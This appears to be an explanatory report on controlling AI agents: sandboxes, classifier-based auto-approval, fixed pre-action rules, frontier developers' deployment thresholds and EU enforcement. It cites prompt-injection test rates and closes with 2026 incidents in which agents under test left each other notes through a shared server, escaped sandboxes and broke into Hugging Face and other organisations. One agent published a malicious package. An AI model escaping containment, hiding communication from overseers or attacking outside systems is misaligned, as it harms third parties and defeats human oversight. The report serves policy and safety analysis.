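The proposed remedy is to run the command in a sandbox first and give the approver a short report of what changed. In both cases the report contained enough evidence to block the command. The median approval took 3.2 seconds with the report and 3.3 without it. A sandbox run is a practical way to deal with scripts whose effects nobody can predict by reading them, but it can't fully show what would happen outside the sandbox, such as how a customer's system would respond to a request.

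Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to test attacks that hide instructions in web pages and other content. None of 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. But even with permission checks off, attacks on the latest Claude models succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average, so auto mode can have added very little protection in this test.

Automatic review had a clearer effect with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, where it reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 19.03% to 5.83%. The testers had optimised the attacks against an older Claude model, so neither result shows how well the controls would resist an attacker who adapted to them.

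Evidence from real use is limited too. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. Users may choose manual approval for different kinds of work, and an AI model graded the sessions, so auto mode may not have caused the difference.

### Rules, sandboxes and model screening compared

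A classifier's verdict depends on a model's judgement. The alternative is *pre-action authorisation*, in which software compares each proposed tool call with fixed rules, such as a payment limit or a list of approved recipients. Uchibeke (2026), in *Before the Tool Call*, compares this with sandboxing and with screening by a model. The main differences are:

| Control | What it catches | What it misses |
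|---|---|---|
| Pre-action authorisation | Calls that break a written rule | Permitted calls with unexpected side effects |
| Sandbox | Access to files or servers outside the boundary | Misuse of access inside the boundary |
| Model screening | Some dangerous actions that nobody wrote a rule for | A share that is hard to predict and depends on the test |

Suppose an agent with a limit of $100 per payment tries to charge $500 through an approved payment service. A fixed rule blocks the charge. A sandbox lets it through because the agent is allowed to contact that service, and a screening model may not flag it. If the agent instead runs a faulty program that tries to change system files, the payment rule doesn't apply, but the sandbox can contain the damage.

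Uchibeke tested fixed rules in a public contest in which people tried to persuade an AI banking agent to make unauthorised transfers. 74.6% of attempts succeeded under permissive rules, compared with none of 879 under the strictest. This shows that the software enforced its rules after people had fooled the model, but not that the rules could block unauthorised transfers while allowing legitimate ones, because the paper describes the strictest policy as having "zero capabilities, $0 limit". Uchibeke founded the company that makes the software.

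Another advantage of fixed rules is that engineers can examine them in advance, or even prove that software enforces them, as containment verification does for a small framework. An operator can combine such rules with a sandbox and a classifier, but all three may still depend on the same configuration. In 2026, several agents under test reached real systems that their operators thought were inaccessible.

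Researchers and companies have concentrated on different controls. Wang and colleagues counted how many of 59 papers and 21 products used each kind, as of April 2026:

| Control | Papers | Products |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on folders, tools or networks | 4 | 16 |
| Approval of individual actions | 5 | 15 |
| Written policies | 13 | 14 |
| Labels that mark data as trusted or untrusted | 8 | 0 |
| Automatic checks against the user's request | 5 | 0 |

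Wang and colleagues take the zero in the last row as evidence that developers have found human participation indispensable. That is hard to reconcile with auto mode, which uses a classifier to check actions against the user's request. Anthropic had already described auto mode publicly by then, and four months later it was the default for many users.

The argument about written policies is stronger. Many products let users write rules in ordinary language, but the agent has to interpret and follow them. Setting rules that separate software enforces usually takes programming or administrator skills, so people without those skills get weaker protection.

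### What restriction costs

The study by Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026), in *Permission Denied*, measured how much success agents give up under tighter limits. They ran 12 coding agents on 89 tasks, three times each, first with almost no restrictions and then under stricter policies. The strictest gave the agents no administrator rights, let them write to only a few folders and restricted their network access to a fixed list. Every agent completed fewer tasks and cost more to run. These three show the range:

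| Agent | Change in success rate | Change in cost |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | −7.1 points | +167.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | −18.0 points | +16.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | −18.3 points | +21.4% |

Seven of the tasks required something the policy prohibited, so part of the loss, at most 7.9 points, was unavoidable. The other 82 tasks still had a permitted solution, though in 32 cases it differed from the benchmark's own. The scoring software also rejected some valid solutions under the strict policy, so the true losses were slightly smaller than measured.

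The agents learned of the restrictions only when an action failed. They rarely gave up early. More often, they ran out of time or submitted a wrong solution. Telling an agent its limits at the start might recover some of the loss, but the experiment didn't test this.

GPT-5.6 Luna lost 15.3 of its 18 points when the researchers removed only its administrator rights, so the network and folder limits lowered its score little further. The benchmark assumes that agents can change anything on the machine. A company that installed the necessary tools in advance would probably see a smaller drop.

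A narrower restriction can also interfere much less with an agent's work. Baheri and Wei's shield blocked only a few routes to harm and did not reduce the number of tasks the largest model completed.

### Official guidance on agents' permissions

Governments have begun to recommend limits of this kind. Singapore's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, published in January 2026, recommends that organisations limit an agent's access to tools and data before deployment and decide which steps need human approval. It also notes that people may come to trust an agent too much to review its work properly. In April, the American cybersecurity agency CISA and signals intelligence agency NSA issued joint guidance that also recommends least privilege, which means giving an agent only the access its task requires.

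These measures work best when one organisation controls every agent involved. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, examine what happens when it doesn't. They distinguish three situations:

- In *singular governance*, one organisation controls all the agents, as when the billing company runs several on its own network.
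- In *federated governance*, organisations agree on common rules for a shared environment. The billing agent might negotiate with a supplier's agent in an online marketplace.
- In *open environments*, agents meet on public networks with no central authority.

An organisation has less control in each successive situation, because it can't restrict other people's agents. For open environments, the report considers two options, to "lock down the operating scope" or to let general-purpose agents take part under governance shared among many bodies.

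Restricting an agent's scope extends the principle of least privilege. The billing company could let its agent contact only three known suppliers and accept only standard invoices. The agent could no longer find a cheaper supplier, but a stranger's agent would have far fewer ways to mislead it. The known suppliers' agents could still send false information, so the company would also need payment limits.

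### Proposals for legal limits

The guidance is voluntary, and some writers want binding limits on what agents do on their own. Europe's General Data Protection Regulation already restricts fully automated decisions that seriously affect someone, such as refusing a loan. A company can't escape the rule by having an employee approve every decision without looking at it, because regulators expect the human review to be meaningful. This requirement is hard to enforce if people approve by habit.

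The computer scientist Takayuki Osogami argued in 2025 that regulators should judge agents by how autonomously they operate, based on the sequences of actions they carry out by themselves. Many existing rules instead rely on the computing power used to train a model. That measure can miss abilities that an agent gains by doing more computation while it works.

A law based on this idea might require human approval after a certain number of actions, and an inspector could check compliance from logs. But the number of actions is a poor measure of danger, because the billing agent could read 10,000 files harmlessly or delete the customer table with one command. A useful law would also have to consider what the actions could affect.

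Boddy and Joseph (2025), in *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents*, propose measuring agency inside the model. They divide it into three parts:

- *Preference rigidity* is how consistently the system keeps the same preferences across tasks.
- *Independent operation* is how far it proceeds without asking a person.
- *Goal persistence* is how strongly it keeps pursuing a goal when it meets obstacles.

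Boddy and Joseph's method would use *linear probes*, simple statistical tools that detect patterns in a model's internal activity. Researchers would train one set of probes to measure each quality and another to change it. While the model ran, software would adjust the model's internal activity until the measurement reached a chosen level. They call these controls "agency sliders".

Regulators could then require tests before deployment, set different limits for different industries and ban agents above a certain level of agency. Insurers could charge more for agents with higher agency. Because the controls act inside the model, Boddy and Joseph expect them to be harder to deceive than output monitoring.

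The sliders haven't yet been built or tested, so it isn't known whether the probes would measure agency reliably or how much usefulness an agent would lose. A low score would also be a poor substitute for restricted access, because an agent with little persistence can still delete a database if it holds the password.

The right settings are also hard to choose. Boddy and Joseph suggest that agents in critical infrastructure could have high goal persistence for reliability, but low independence. But persistence also gives an agent more chances to get a harmful action past a shield, so regulators would have to test each combination of settings with the safeguards in place.

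The physicist Anthony Aguirre proposes broader limits in *Keep the Future Human* (2025). He would cap the computing power available to AI systems and impose the strictest liability on developers whose systems combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence. This combination worries him most, and he argues that people could get most of the benefits of AI from "tool AI", which lacks at least one of the three. A system that predicts protein structures, for example, can be extremely capable without being general or autonomous.

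This would still allow many useful products, but the boundary is hard to draw. Current coding agents already have a good deal of all three qualities, so a law would have to specify how much of each is too much. A cap on computing power is easier to check, but Osogami points out that computing power is an imperfect guide to what an agent can do.

### Pressure to widen the limits

The writer Gwern Branwen gave the best-known argument against relying on tool AI in "Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs" (2016). The essay gives two reasons why companies might turn tools into agents. A tool that only gives advice has to wait for a person to act on it, so a competitor with an agent can work faster and at lower cost. Agents may also become more capable than tools, because they can choose which information to gather, which experiments to run and where to spend their computing time.

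Recent experience supports the first part of this argument. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that Claude Code works nine times longer between interruptions in auto mode than under the previous default. Anthropic also found that auto mode users on its Team and Enterprise plans complete about 25% more code changes. That difference may partly reflect more productive teams adopting auto mode first, but a company can worry about falling behind its rivals without proof that auto mode caused the gain.

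Giving agents more autonomy doesn't always reduce safety. Gusto, a payroll software company, adopted auto mode because frequent prompts were pushing its engineers towards switching off permission checks. In such a company, an automatic check with a 17% miss rate may be a large improvement. A law that required approval of every action could reduce safety if it led people to approve everything.

Gwern's argument is a prediction about incentives, which laws can change. If every company in a market has to withhold live database passwords from its agents, none of them loses business to a rival that takes the risk. Liability and insurance could have a similar effect by making careless companies pay for the damage. Competitors in countries without such rules would still have an advantage, which is one reason Aguirre wants international agreement.

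The least burdensome restrictions would be the easiest to defend against this pressure, and they are also likely to be the easiest to enforce. An inspector can check whether an agent has a database password, but nobody can yet measure an agent's goal persistence reliably enough to write a limit on it into law.

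## Deployment thresholds at frontier AI developers and in the EU code

The company with the billing agent can withhold a password from the agent, but it did not train the agent's model. A few *frontier developers*, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI, train the most capable models and decide who may use them and on what terms. Most have published a safety framework with conditions for release. These conditions play the role that casualty caps play in rocket licensing, but each developer writes its own, and hardly any of the conditions limit the probability of harm.

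### Risk thresholds and capability thresholds

In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) propose that developers adopt risk budgets like those in other industries, which they call *risk thresholds*. For example, a risk threshold might require that a new model not raise the yearly chance of a billion-dollar cyberattack by more than 0.1 percentage points. A capability threshold refers only to what a model can do, such as breaking into well-defended computer systems without human help.

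A developer could apply a risk threshold directly, as a rocket operator does. It would estimate the risk of releasing the model, compare the estimate with the limit, and add safeguards until the risk was low enough. It could also use the risk threshold indirectly, to decide where its capability thresholds should be:

1. Choose the acceptable level of risk.
2. Model the ways in which the harm could happen.
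3. Find the level of ability at which the estimated risk would exceed the limit without further safeguards.
4. Make that ability the capability threshold, and require the safeguards once a model reaches it.

After that, staff only need to test what a model can do, which is much easier than estimating what millions of people will do with it. Koessler and colleagues recommend relying mainly on this indirect approach for now. They think risk thresholds should inform decisions but not determine them, much as the NRC uses its safety goals for reactors.

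A limit chosen in advance makes it harder for a developer to look at a risk estimate and then declare it acceptable. A common unit, such as expected deaths, helps the developer divide its effort between reducing different risks, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. A numerical limit also leaves the developer free to find cheaper safeguards.

The main objection is that nobody can yet estimate these risks reliably. A company that wants to release a model also has a reason to estimate them low. Koessler and colleagues suggest asking separate assessors about each step of an attack, such as acquiring a pathogen or releasing it, which would make the overall estimate harder to manipulate. A developer can also run capability tests half-heartedly, but an outsider with access to the model can repeat them, whereas there may never be a way to check a forecast of a rare disaster.

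### Aviation's limit and the developers' conditions

In American aviation, a failure that would prevent an aircraft from flying on and landing safely should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. Regulators based this figure on the accident record. Large aircraft had about one serious accident per million flight-hours, and roughly a tenth of these came from faults in the aircraft's own systems. To do no worse, a new design's systems could cause at most one such accident per 10 million hours. Regulators assumed there were about a hundred possible catastrophic failures and allowed each a hundredth of that rate.

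AI developers publish little that compares with this. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored 12 developers' frameworks against 65 criteria, many of them adapted from aviation, nuclear power and finance. The median score was 18%, and Anthropic's was the highest at 34%. Every developer scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and many thresholds relied on words such as "severe" without a way to measure them. The scores cover written commitments, so a developer's practice may be better or worse, and some frameworks have since changed.

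The low scores partly reflect how new the field is. But a developer that adopted the best practices already in use among its peers would score 54%, so much of the gap comes from companies' choices. Ziosi and colleagues note that in standard risk management, an organisation sets its criteria for acceptable risk before it looks for hazards. An AI developer that begins with a list of dangerous abilities may never set those criteria.

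Developers mostly publish three kinds of condition. OpenAI's 2025 framework used capability thresholds, with a "Critical" level in cybersecurity for a model that could, by itself, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems. Meta's 2025 framework included a judgement of *marginal risk*, the risk a model adds to what exists without it, which considered whether the model would uniquely enable a catastrophe. xAI set cut-offs on two benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions.

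| Condition | Example | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Risk threshold | Aviation's one in a billion per flight-hour | Nothing essential, if the estimate is sound |
| Capability threshold | OpenAI's Critical level | How likely anyone is to do harm with the ability |
| Marginal risk | Meta's test of unique enablement | The total risk from all models together |
| Benchmark cut-off | xAI's limit on restricted queries answered | How a score translates into harm |

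### xAI's two numerical cut-offs

xAI (2025), in the framework it published that August, set two conditions for deployment. A model had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry. It also had to be dishonest less than 1 time in 2 on MASK, a benchmark that compares a model's answer to a neutral question with its answer when someone pressures it to lie.

xAI (2025) kept both cut-offs in its December revision, but xAI (2026) removed them in the version that took effect on 30 June. The company now promises to proceed only if it judges the risk acceptable, after considering risk tiers, safety margins and "an overall judgment based on all the available evidence". It no longer gives a number for any of these.

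The old cut-offs were weak even while they applied. If a model answered restricted questions 1 time in 20 and attempts were independent, someone who tried 14 phrasings of a question would have about an even chance of getting an answer. AI Lab Watch's *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* objected that MASK has almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI system pursues harmful goals of its own. That seems largely right, because a model that never lied on the benchmark could still delete a database.

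xAI also made an exception almost at once. According to *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, the company said that the MASK results for Grok Code Fast 1, a coding model, posed no serious concern because it didn't expect people to use the model as a general assistant. The framework contained no such exception. A coding agent can change files and run programs, so its dishonesty may matter more than a chatbot's.

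xAI's *Grok 4.20 model card* (2026) shows how much a number depends on the setting. In ordinary chat, the model complied with 0% to 2% of harmful requests, even when testers tried to trick it. On AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful tasks for agents that use tools, the rate was 30%. In a third test, hidden instructions in the agent's data succeeded in hijacking it 33% of the time. The cut-off on restricted questions didn't cover either of the agent tests.

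The frameworks specify how severe an event must be to count as a catastrophe. In August 2025 xAI focused on events with more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage. In December it adopted the definition in a California law, which covers death or serious injury to more than 50 people. Either threshold could be used in a risk budget, but a budget also needs a maximum acceptable probability for such an event, which the frameworks do not set.

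### Why testing cannot supply the numbers

Suppose a developer wants to show that its agent causes serious harm in fewer than 1 in a million tasks. If the true rate is p, the chance of n independent tasks without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. For 95% confidence, that chance must be at most 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≈ 3 / p.

If p is 1 in a million, the developer needs about 3 million tasks in a row without a failure. If one task fails, the requirement rises to about 4.7 million tasks.

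The billing agent does about 200 tasks a day, so 3 million would take it 41 years. A hundred copies could finish in 150 days, but the developer might well have replaced the model by then, and the new one would need its own tests. Even this result would not show that the agent meets the company's budget of 0.001 losses a year, because at 73,000 tasks a year, a rate of 1 in a million gives 0.073 losses. Showing that it meets the budget by testing would take one copy 3,000 years.

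The tasks also have to resemble real use, because a model may behave differently if it can recognise a test, as xAI's 2025 frameworks acknowledge.

Engineers had the same argument earlier about aircraft software. In 1993 Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA showed that testing could not confirm a failure rate of one in a billion per hour. Doing so would require three billion failure-free hours, which is more than 340,000 years for one machine. They also considered running several independently written programs and taking a majority vote. The calculated failure rate would be tiny, but only if the programs failed independently, and confirming that precisely enough would take as much testing as before. The AI judges in Yang's experiment often missed the same dangerous actions, which shows why independence can't be assumed.

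Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini made a related argument the same year. Suppose an analyst starts with almost no opinion about a program's failure rate and then sees it run for T hours without failing. Under a standard way of expressing that ignorance, the chance that it will survive another t hours is

T / (T + t).

When t = T, this probability is one half, so after 3 million successful tasks the analyst should expect only an even chance of completing the next 3 million without a failure. Someone who is much more confident must have other evidence, such as a proof or experience with very similar programs. Littlewood and Strigini examined these kinds of evidence and found none strong enough to support a claimed failure rate of one in a billion.

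Aviation engineers partly avoid this problem by calculating failure rates only for hardware. For software, they rely on strict rules for how people write and check it. A flight control program also changes slowly and does one job. Developers of language models can't yet write comparable rules because they don't know which training choices make a model safe.

Other safeguards can reduce how much testing a model needs. If a shield independently catches 99 of every 100 harmful actions, the model can fail a hundred times as often within the same risk budget, and the developer needs a hundredth as many test tasks. This only helps if someone has tested the shield and checked whether it and the model could fail for the same reasons.

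### Estimating risk from scenarios

Risk modellers reply that they can estimate a tiny probability by dividing a disaster into steps that are each fairly likely, estimating the probability of each step and multiplying the results, as in a nuclear plant's event tree. In December 2025 Steve Barrett, Malcolm Murray and colleagues, working with the French non-profit SaferAI, published nine such models of AI-assisted cyberattacks. Each model estimates how AI changes the number of attackers, how often they attack, their chance of success and the damage they cause.

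The following version uses invented figures for ransomware, in which criminals lock a victim's files and demand payment.

| Factor | Without the AI model | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 50 | 60 |
| Attempts per group each year | 4 | 5 |
| Chance of getting into the network | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Chance of then reaching important machines | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Chance that backups fail | 0.5 | 0.5 |
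| Loss per successful attack | $2 million | $2 million |
| Expected yearly loss | $40 million | $90 million |

If an AI model adds $50 million of harm a year and the risk threshold allows an increase of $20 million, the developer must find safeguards that prevent at least 60% of the added harm, or not release the model.

A developer can use the same calculation to set a capability threshold. Barrett and colleagues asked human experts, and language models acting as experts, to link scores on hacking benchmarks to the factors in the risk model. They combined the estimates by *Monte Carlo simulation*, which repeats the calculation many times with values drawn from each estimate's range of uncertainty. In the invented case, suppose that a weaker model that solves 30% of the benchmark would add exactly $20 million. The developer could set its threshold at 30%, or somewhat lower to allow for error.

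This answers the 1993 arguments for some risks. None of the probabilities in the table is near one in a billion, and analysts can compare the first column with police and insurance records of attacks. But errors in the estimates also multiply. If the number of groups, the attempts per group, the overall chance of success and the loss per attack are each 1.5 times the estimate, the expected loss with AI is about $456 million, not $90 million.

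The steps may also depend on each other. Suppose half the targets are poorly defended, and attackers get in with probability 0.9 and then reach important machines with probability 0.7. For the other half, both probabilities are 0.1. Multiplying the average probabilities, 0.5 and 0.4, gives 0.20, but the true chance of both steps succeeding is 0.32. A *Bayesian network*, which records how each factor depends on the others, avoids this mistake if the modellers know about the dependence. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, warn that experts find it hard to estimate the many figures such a network requires.

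Unprecedented disasters are harder to model than ransomware attacks. Jackson and colleagues point out that classical risk assessment relies on engineers being able to list the ways a system might fail, which is a poor assumption for general-purpose models in open environments. One adaptation they describe guides assessors systematically through a model's abilities, knowledge and access to tools, then gives a range for each risk instead of a single figure. This may well find hazards that a short list of popular scenarios would miss. But there are no records of AI agents escaping their developers' control on a catastrophic scale, so the probabilities for that case remain largely expert opinion, and the whole argument may also be wrong.

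Like reactor assessments, scenario models are for now more useful for comparing safeguards than for certifying total risk. Even a developer that doubted the $90 million figure could use the ransomware table to see that better backups would help against every group, whether or not the group used AI.

### Whether the thresholds bind

A threshold protects people only if the developer keeps to it even when doing so puts it at a disadvantage. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy once committed the company to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Anthropic dropped that pledge in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The policy now relies heavily on published risk reports and safety plans, so outsiders may learn more about the risk but have less assurance that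 Anthropic will pause.

OpenAI's threshold had more visible effects. In August 2026 the company said it could not rule out that its unreleased model GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity, and it paused any internal work on the model if that work didn't meet stricter controls. On 1 September it confirmed that Astra had crossed the threshold, and two days later it began releasing the model. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests, and only a small group can use the model's full abilities.

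Reaching the top level therefore didn't stop the release, as a capability threshold is only meant to trigger safeguards. However, it doesn't quantify the risk that remains with those safeguards in place. If the refusals fail against one determined attacker in 100, the release may be reasonable or reckless, depending on how many such attackers there are and how much damage they could do.

Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI shelved the planned October release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope. This is good evidence that a developer will sometimes give up a valuable product for safety reasons. It is weaker evidence that published thresholds bind developers, because a company that stops one release at its own discretion can also allow the next.

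The law may eventually make these commitments firmer. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish their frameworks and allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of them, though Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what counts as a violation. Such a law could also discourage developers from setting precise limits, because an inspector can prove that a model answered 6% of restricted questions when the limit was 5% much more easily than that a company misjudged an "acceptable" risk. Legislators could reduce this problem by requiring numerical limits, regardless of who sets them.

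Stelling and colleagues also found that the companies have few people whose job is to raise objections. Seven of the 12 frameworks scored zero for internal audit, and only Anthropic described a dedicated executive risk officer in detail.

### Safety cases that begin before deployment

A condition for release does not prevent harm during training or testing. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, while OpenAI was evaluating models it had not yet released publicly.

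Feakins and colleagues find the same gap in safety cases for AI. Much of this work is about whether a finished model is safe to deploy, and its main evidence is a lack of dangerous behaviour in tests. They point out that an aircraft is safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout its development, and that testing is only one step in the argument for its safety. They warn that a safety case written at the end of development can become "paper safety", a document that justifies a decision already made.

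OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, deals with the training stage, before release. A safety case for a training run has to cover different questions from a case for release. It needs evidence that the agent can't reach outside systems, that someone will notice if it tries, and that staff can stop every copy in time. If the model gains new abilities during training, the case also needs a rule for when to stop and reassess.

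Much of this evidence would be easier to check because it would concern firewalls, passwords and monitors rather than the model's intentions. For example, the developer could disconnect the test machines and confirm that they have no route to the internet, but it can't confirm in the same way that a model will never try to gain access.

### What the EU code requires

The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models. One way they can comply is by following a voluntary code of practice. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* is an online edition of the part of the code that covers large-scale risks.

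A developer that signs the EU code must define risk tiers for the main dangers. The tiers must be measurable and based on model capabilities, though developers may add risk estimates. At least one tier must be higher than any the model has reached. The developer must also explain why its use of the tiers keeps each individual risk and the total risk acceptable.

The code also requires a safety margin, which must take account of three kinds of uncertainty:

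- The model may become more capable after the assessment.
- The tests may have underestimated its abilities.
- People, or the model itself, may get round the safeguards.

If the risk isn't acceptable, the developer may not proceed. It has to restrict, withhold or withdraw the model as necessary, add safeguards and assess the risk again. Before putting a model on the market, it must send the European Commission's AI Office a report that justifies the decision. The report must also describe foreseeable conditions under which the justification would fail, which gives regulators something specific to watch for.

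The EU code's rules are stricter than most voluntary frameworks because they make the decision to proceed depend on a prior judgement of risk. However, the code doesn't say how much risk is acceptable. A developer must estimate the probability and severity of harm, but can use terms as vague as "moderate" or "unlikely", so two companies could accept risks that differ a thousandfold and describe them with the same word.

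The code calls for "state-of-the-art" risk modelling, but Jackson and colleagues report that there is no agreement on what that is. As a result, xAI's current framework uses the code's language about tiers, margins and acceptable risk but contains fewer numbers than the version it replaced.

### Enforcement since August 2026

At first, the AI Office could do little to check developers' claims. According to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*, OpenAI offered the Commission access to a cybersecurity model in May 2026. By then, Anthropic had held four or five meetings about its Mythos model without agreeing to give access.

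The Commission's enforcement powers took effect on 2 August. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that the AI Office can now demand technical documents, evaluate models itself, order corrections and impose fines. KIRO 7's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* adds that the office was gaining 38 staff and that the EU can cut off a company's access to its market.

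The office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes one set covering safety, outside evaluation and monitoring after release. Another set went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. The requests are legally binding, and companies can be fined for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers.

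ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that the Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic further about the agents that had reached real systems, asking how many incidents there had been and which had happened in Europe. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said that both companies had filed incident reports but that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press. She added that companies sometimes didn't know what their own agents were doing. If so, their estimates of residual risk are probably too low, because the estimates can't include incidents that nobody noticed.

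Newsit's *Η Κομισιόν βάζει στο «στόχαστρο» OpenAI και Anthropic για κυβερνοεπιθέσεις*, citing Bloomberg's unnamed sources, reports that the Commission plans to open formal investigations in December or January. A spokesperson said the Commission had only requested information and was assessing the replies. Fines could reach 3% of annual sales.

Whether the rules cover these incidents is likely to be disputed, because the Act exempts some research and the agents were being tested when they broke out. Newsit reports that the Commission might treat the breaches as a failure to assess risk during internal research. The code supports a broad reading, because its condition applies to developing and using a model as well as selling it. Under a narrow reading, the AI Office would have to wait until a model reached customers, even if the model had already attacked someone.

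### Who sets the budget

Koessler and colleagues argue that regulators are the most legitimate actors to set risk thresholds, since the public bears the harm. They still want companies to start setting them now, because companies already accept some level of risk whenever they release a model. This division is sensible in the short term but would be a poor permanent arrangement, because a developer gains from a release and bears only part of the loss if it goes wrong.

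Regulators would have trouble choosing a figure too. They often copy limits from other industries, but those limits vary widely. For an accident that kills 1,000 people, the accepted annual frequency ranges from 1 in a million for transporting dangerous substances in Britain to 1 in 100 billion for fixed installations and tunnels in Switzerland. Maritime regulators used revenue and safety figures from aviation to work out how much economic benefit should justify one death. That method would undervalue AI if much of its benefit came from scientific discoveries that earn developers little money.

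A single country's regulator also can't represent everyone at risk. A model released in California can help an attacker anywhere, so people in Brazil or Kenya would bear part of a risk their governments had no role in accepting. An international limit would be fairer, but governments would have to agree on it, and ARIA has moved away from one plan that depended on such agreement.

### Dividing it among developers

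As with rocket launches, a limit on each developer's risk doesn't limit the total risk. The experts who drafted the EU code's safety chapter assumed that it would cover about 5 to 15 developers. If each had a 1 in 10,000 chance a year of causing a catastrophe, the combined chance would be between about 1 in 2,000 and 1 in 670 a year. A limit for each model would be looser still, because one company may release several models a year.

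Regulators could set a limit on total risk and divide it, as they did for aircraft failures. The FAA did the reverse for rockets when it replaced separate limits of 30 in a million each for debris, toxic releases and blast waves with one limit of 100 in a million for all three. The total barely changed, but an operator could now accept more debris risk if its rocket released nothing toxic.

Dividing a total risk budget among competitors is more contentious. Equal shares would favour small developers and give large ones a reason to split into several companies. Shares based on a model's user numbers would protect the biggest companies. Regulators could let developers trade their shares, as some countries do with pollution permits. A developer that found a cheap way to reduce risk could then sell any of its share it didn't need.

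Emissions trading works because inspectors can measure what each plant emits. If AI companies traded shares of a risk budget, they could profit by underestimating their own risk. Equal shares are cruder but seem safer until regulators can check companies' risk estimates.

### When a rival takes more risk

Anthropic's revised policy includes a commitment that depends on what competitors do. OpenAI's 2025 framework also allowed the company to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, but it first had to confirm that the danger had changed and publicly announce the adjustment. Stelling and colleagues found that several frameworks measure risk relative to competitors, and they warn that this could weaken standards across the industry.

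There is a reasonable argument for such clauses. If criminals can already get the same help from a rival's model, a developer prevents little harm by withholding its own. It also loses customers and influence, possibly to the less careful rival.

This argument works best for misuse, where one model can substitute for another, and poorly for accidents by agents. If one company's billing agent has a 1% chance a year of destroying its customers' records, a competitor's agent is no safer as a result, and it adds its own chance of an accident.

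Even for misuse, the result depends on the baseline. Suppose a rule lets each new model raise the yearly chance of a disaster by up to 0.1 percentage points over the models already available. After 20 releases, the chance could have risen by 2 points even though every developer had obeyed the rule. The problem gets worse if a company's baseline also includes the models it expects rivals to release. Koessler and colleagues point out that each company could then behave recklessly partly because it expected the others to.

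A regulator could prevent this by measuring every release against the risk on one fixed date and adding each increase to a shared total. If an openly released model later made a safeguard pointless, the regulator could drop that safeguard for everyone but keep the limits on agents' accidents. It would need to see the developers' evidence to tell these cases apart, which is a good reason for the EU to require risk estimates even while they are too uncertain to base a release decision on.

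## The 2026 incidents in which agents under test reached real systems

In 2026, AI agents broke into real organisations' systems while developers and outside evaluators were testing the agents' hacking ability. A released model usually comes with *classifiers*, separate models that detect and block dangerous hacking requests. During these tests, evaluators switch the classifiers off to measure what the model can do, so that the developer knows which safeguards it will need. Safety then depends mainly on scope restriction, usually a sandbox with no route to the internet.

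### Which layers were in place

The most serious case was the attack on Hugging Face, which OpenAI describes in a technical report from August 2026. OpenAI's agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that test whether a model can exploit software flaws. The agents had no direct internet connection, but they could install software from a package server inside OpenAI's research network. By late May, agents in training runs had used this server to leave each other notes and reach the internet.

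On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and staff traced it to an ExploitGym run that was misusing the server. The on-call team advised that the run could continue. On 4 July the agents' activity crashed the server. OpenAI rebuilt it, blocked the weak points it had found and resumed the tests on 7 July. By the next day, agents were online again by another route. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, gained administrator-level access to some of its systems and copied private code. On 20 July, four days after Hugging Face disclosed the attack, OpenAI linked it to its own agents.

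The news led Anthropic to search its own records. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which its Claude models had broken into real systems, at three organisations in all. The prompts told the models that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. One model, Mythos 5, published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems. In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, that its first search had missed.

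Irregular, a security-testing company, built all four of these evaluations. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reports that models from Meta and OpenAI also got online and compromised outside organisations during tests with Irregular. According to ComplexDiscovery, that OpenAI case is separate from the attack on Hugging Face.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had an incident in late July after it deliberately gave its agents internet access. The Press Trust of India reported that on 20 September an agent in an OpenAI training run got past a network filter and sent a query to an outside chatbot.

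| Case | Scope restriction | Shield and monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face | Present, but agents got out through a shared server | Classifiers and automatic review off; staff let the run continue after an alert in June |
| Tests with Irregular (Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI) | Misconfigured, so internet access was open | In Anthropic's cases, classifiers off and no live monitoring to stop the runs |
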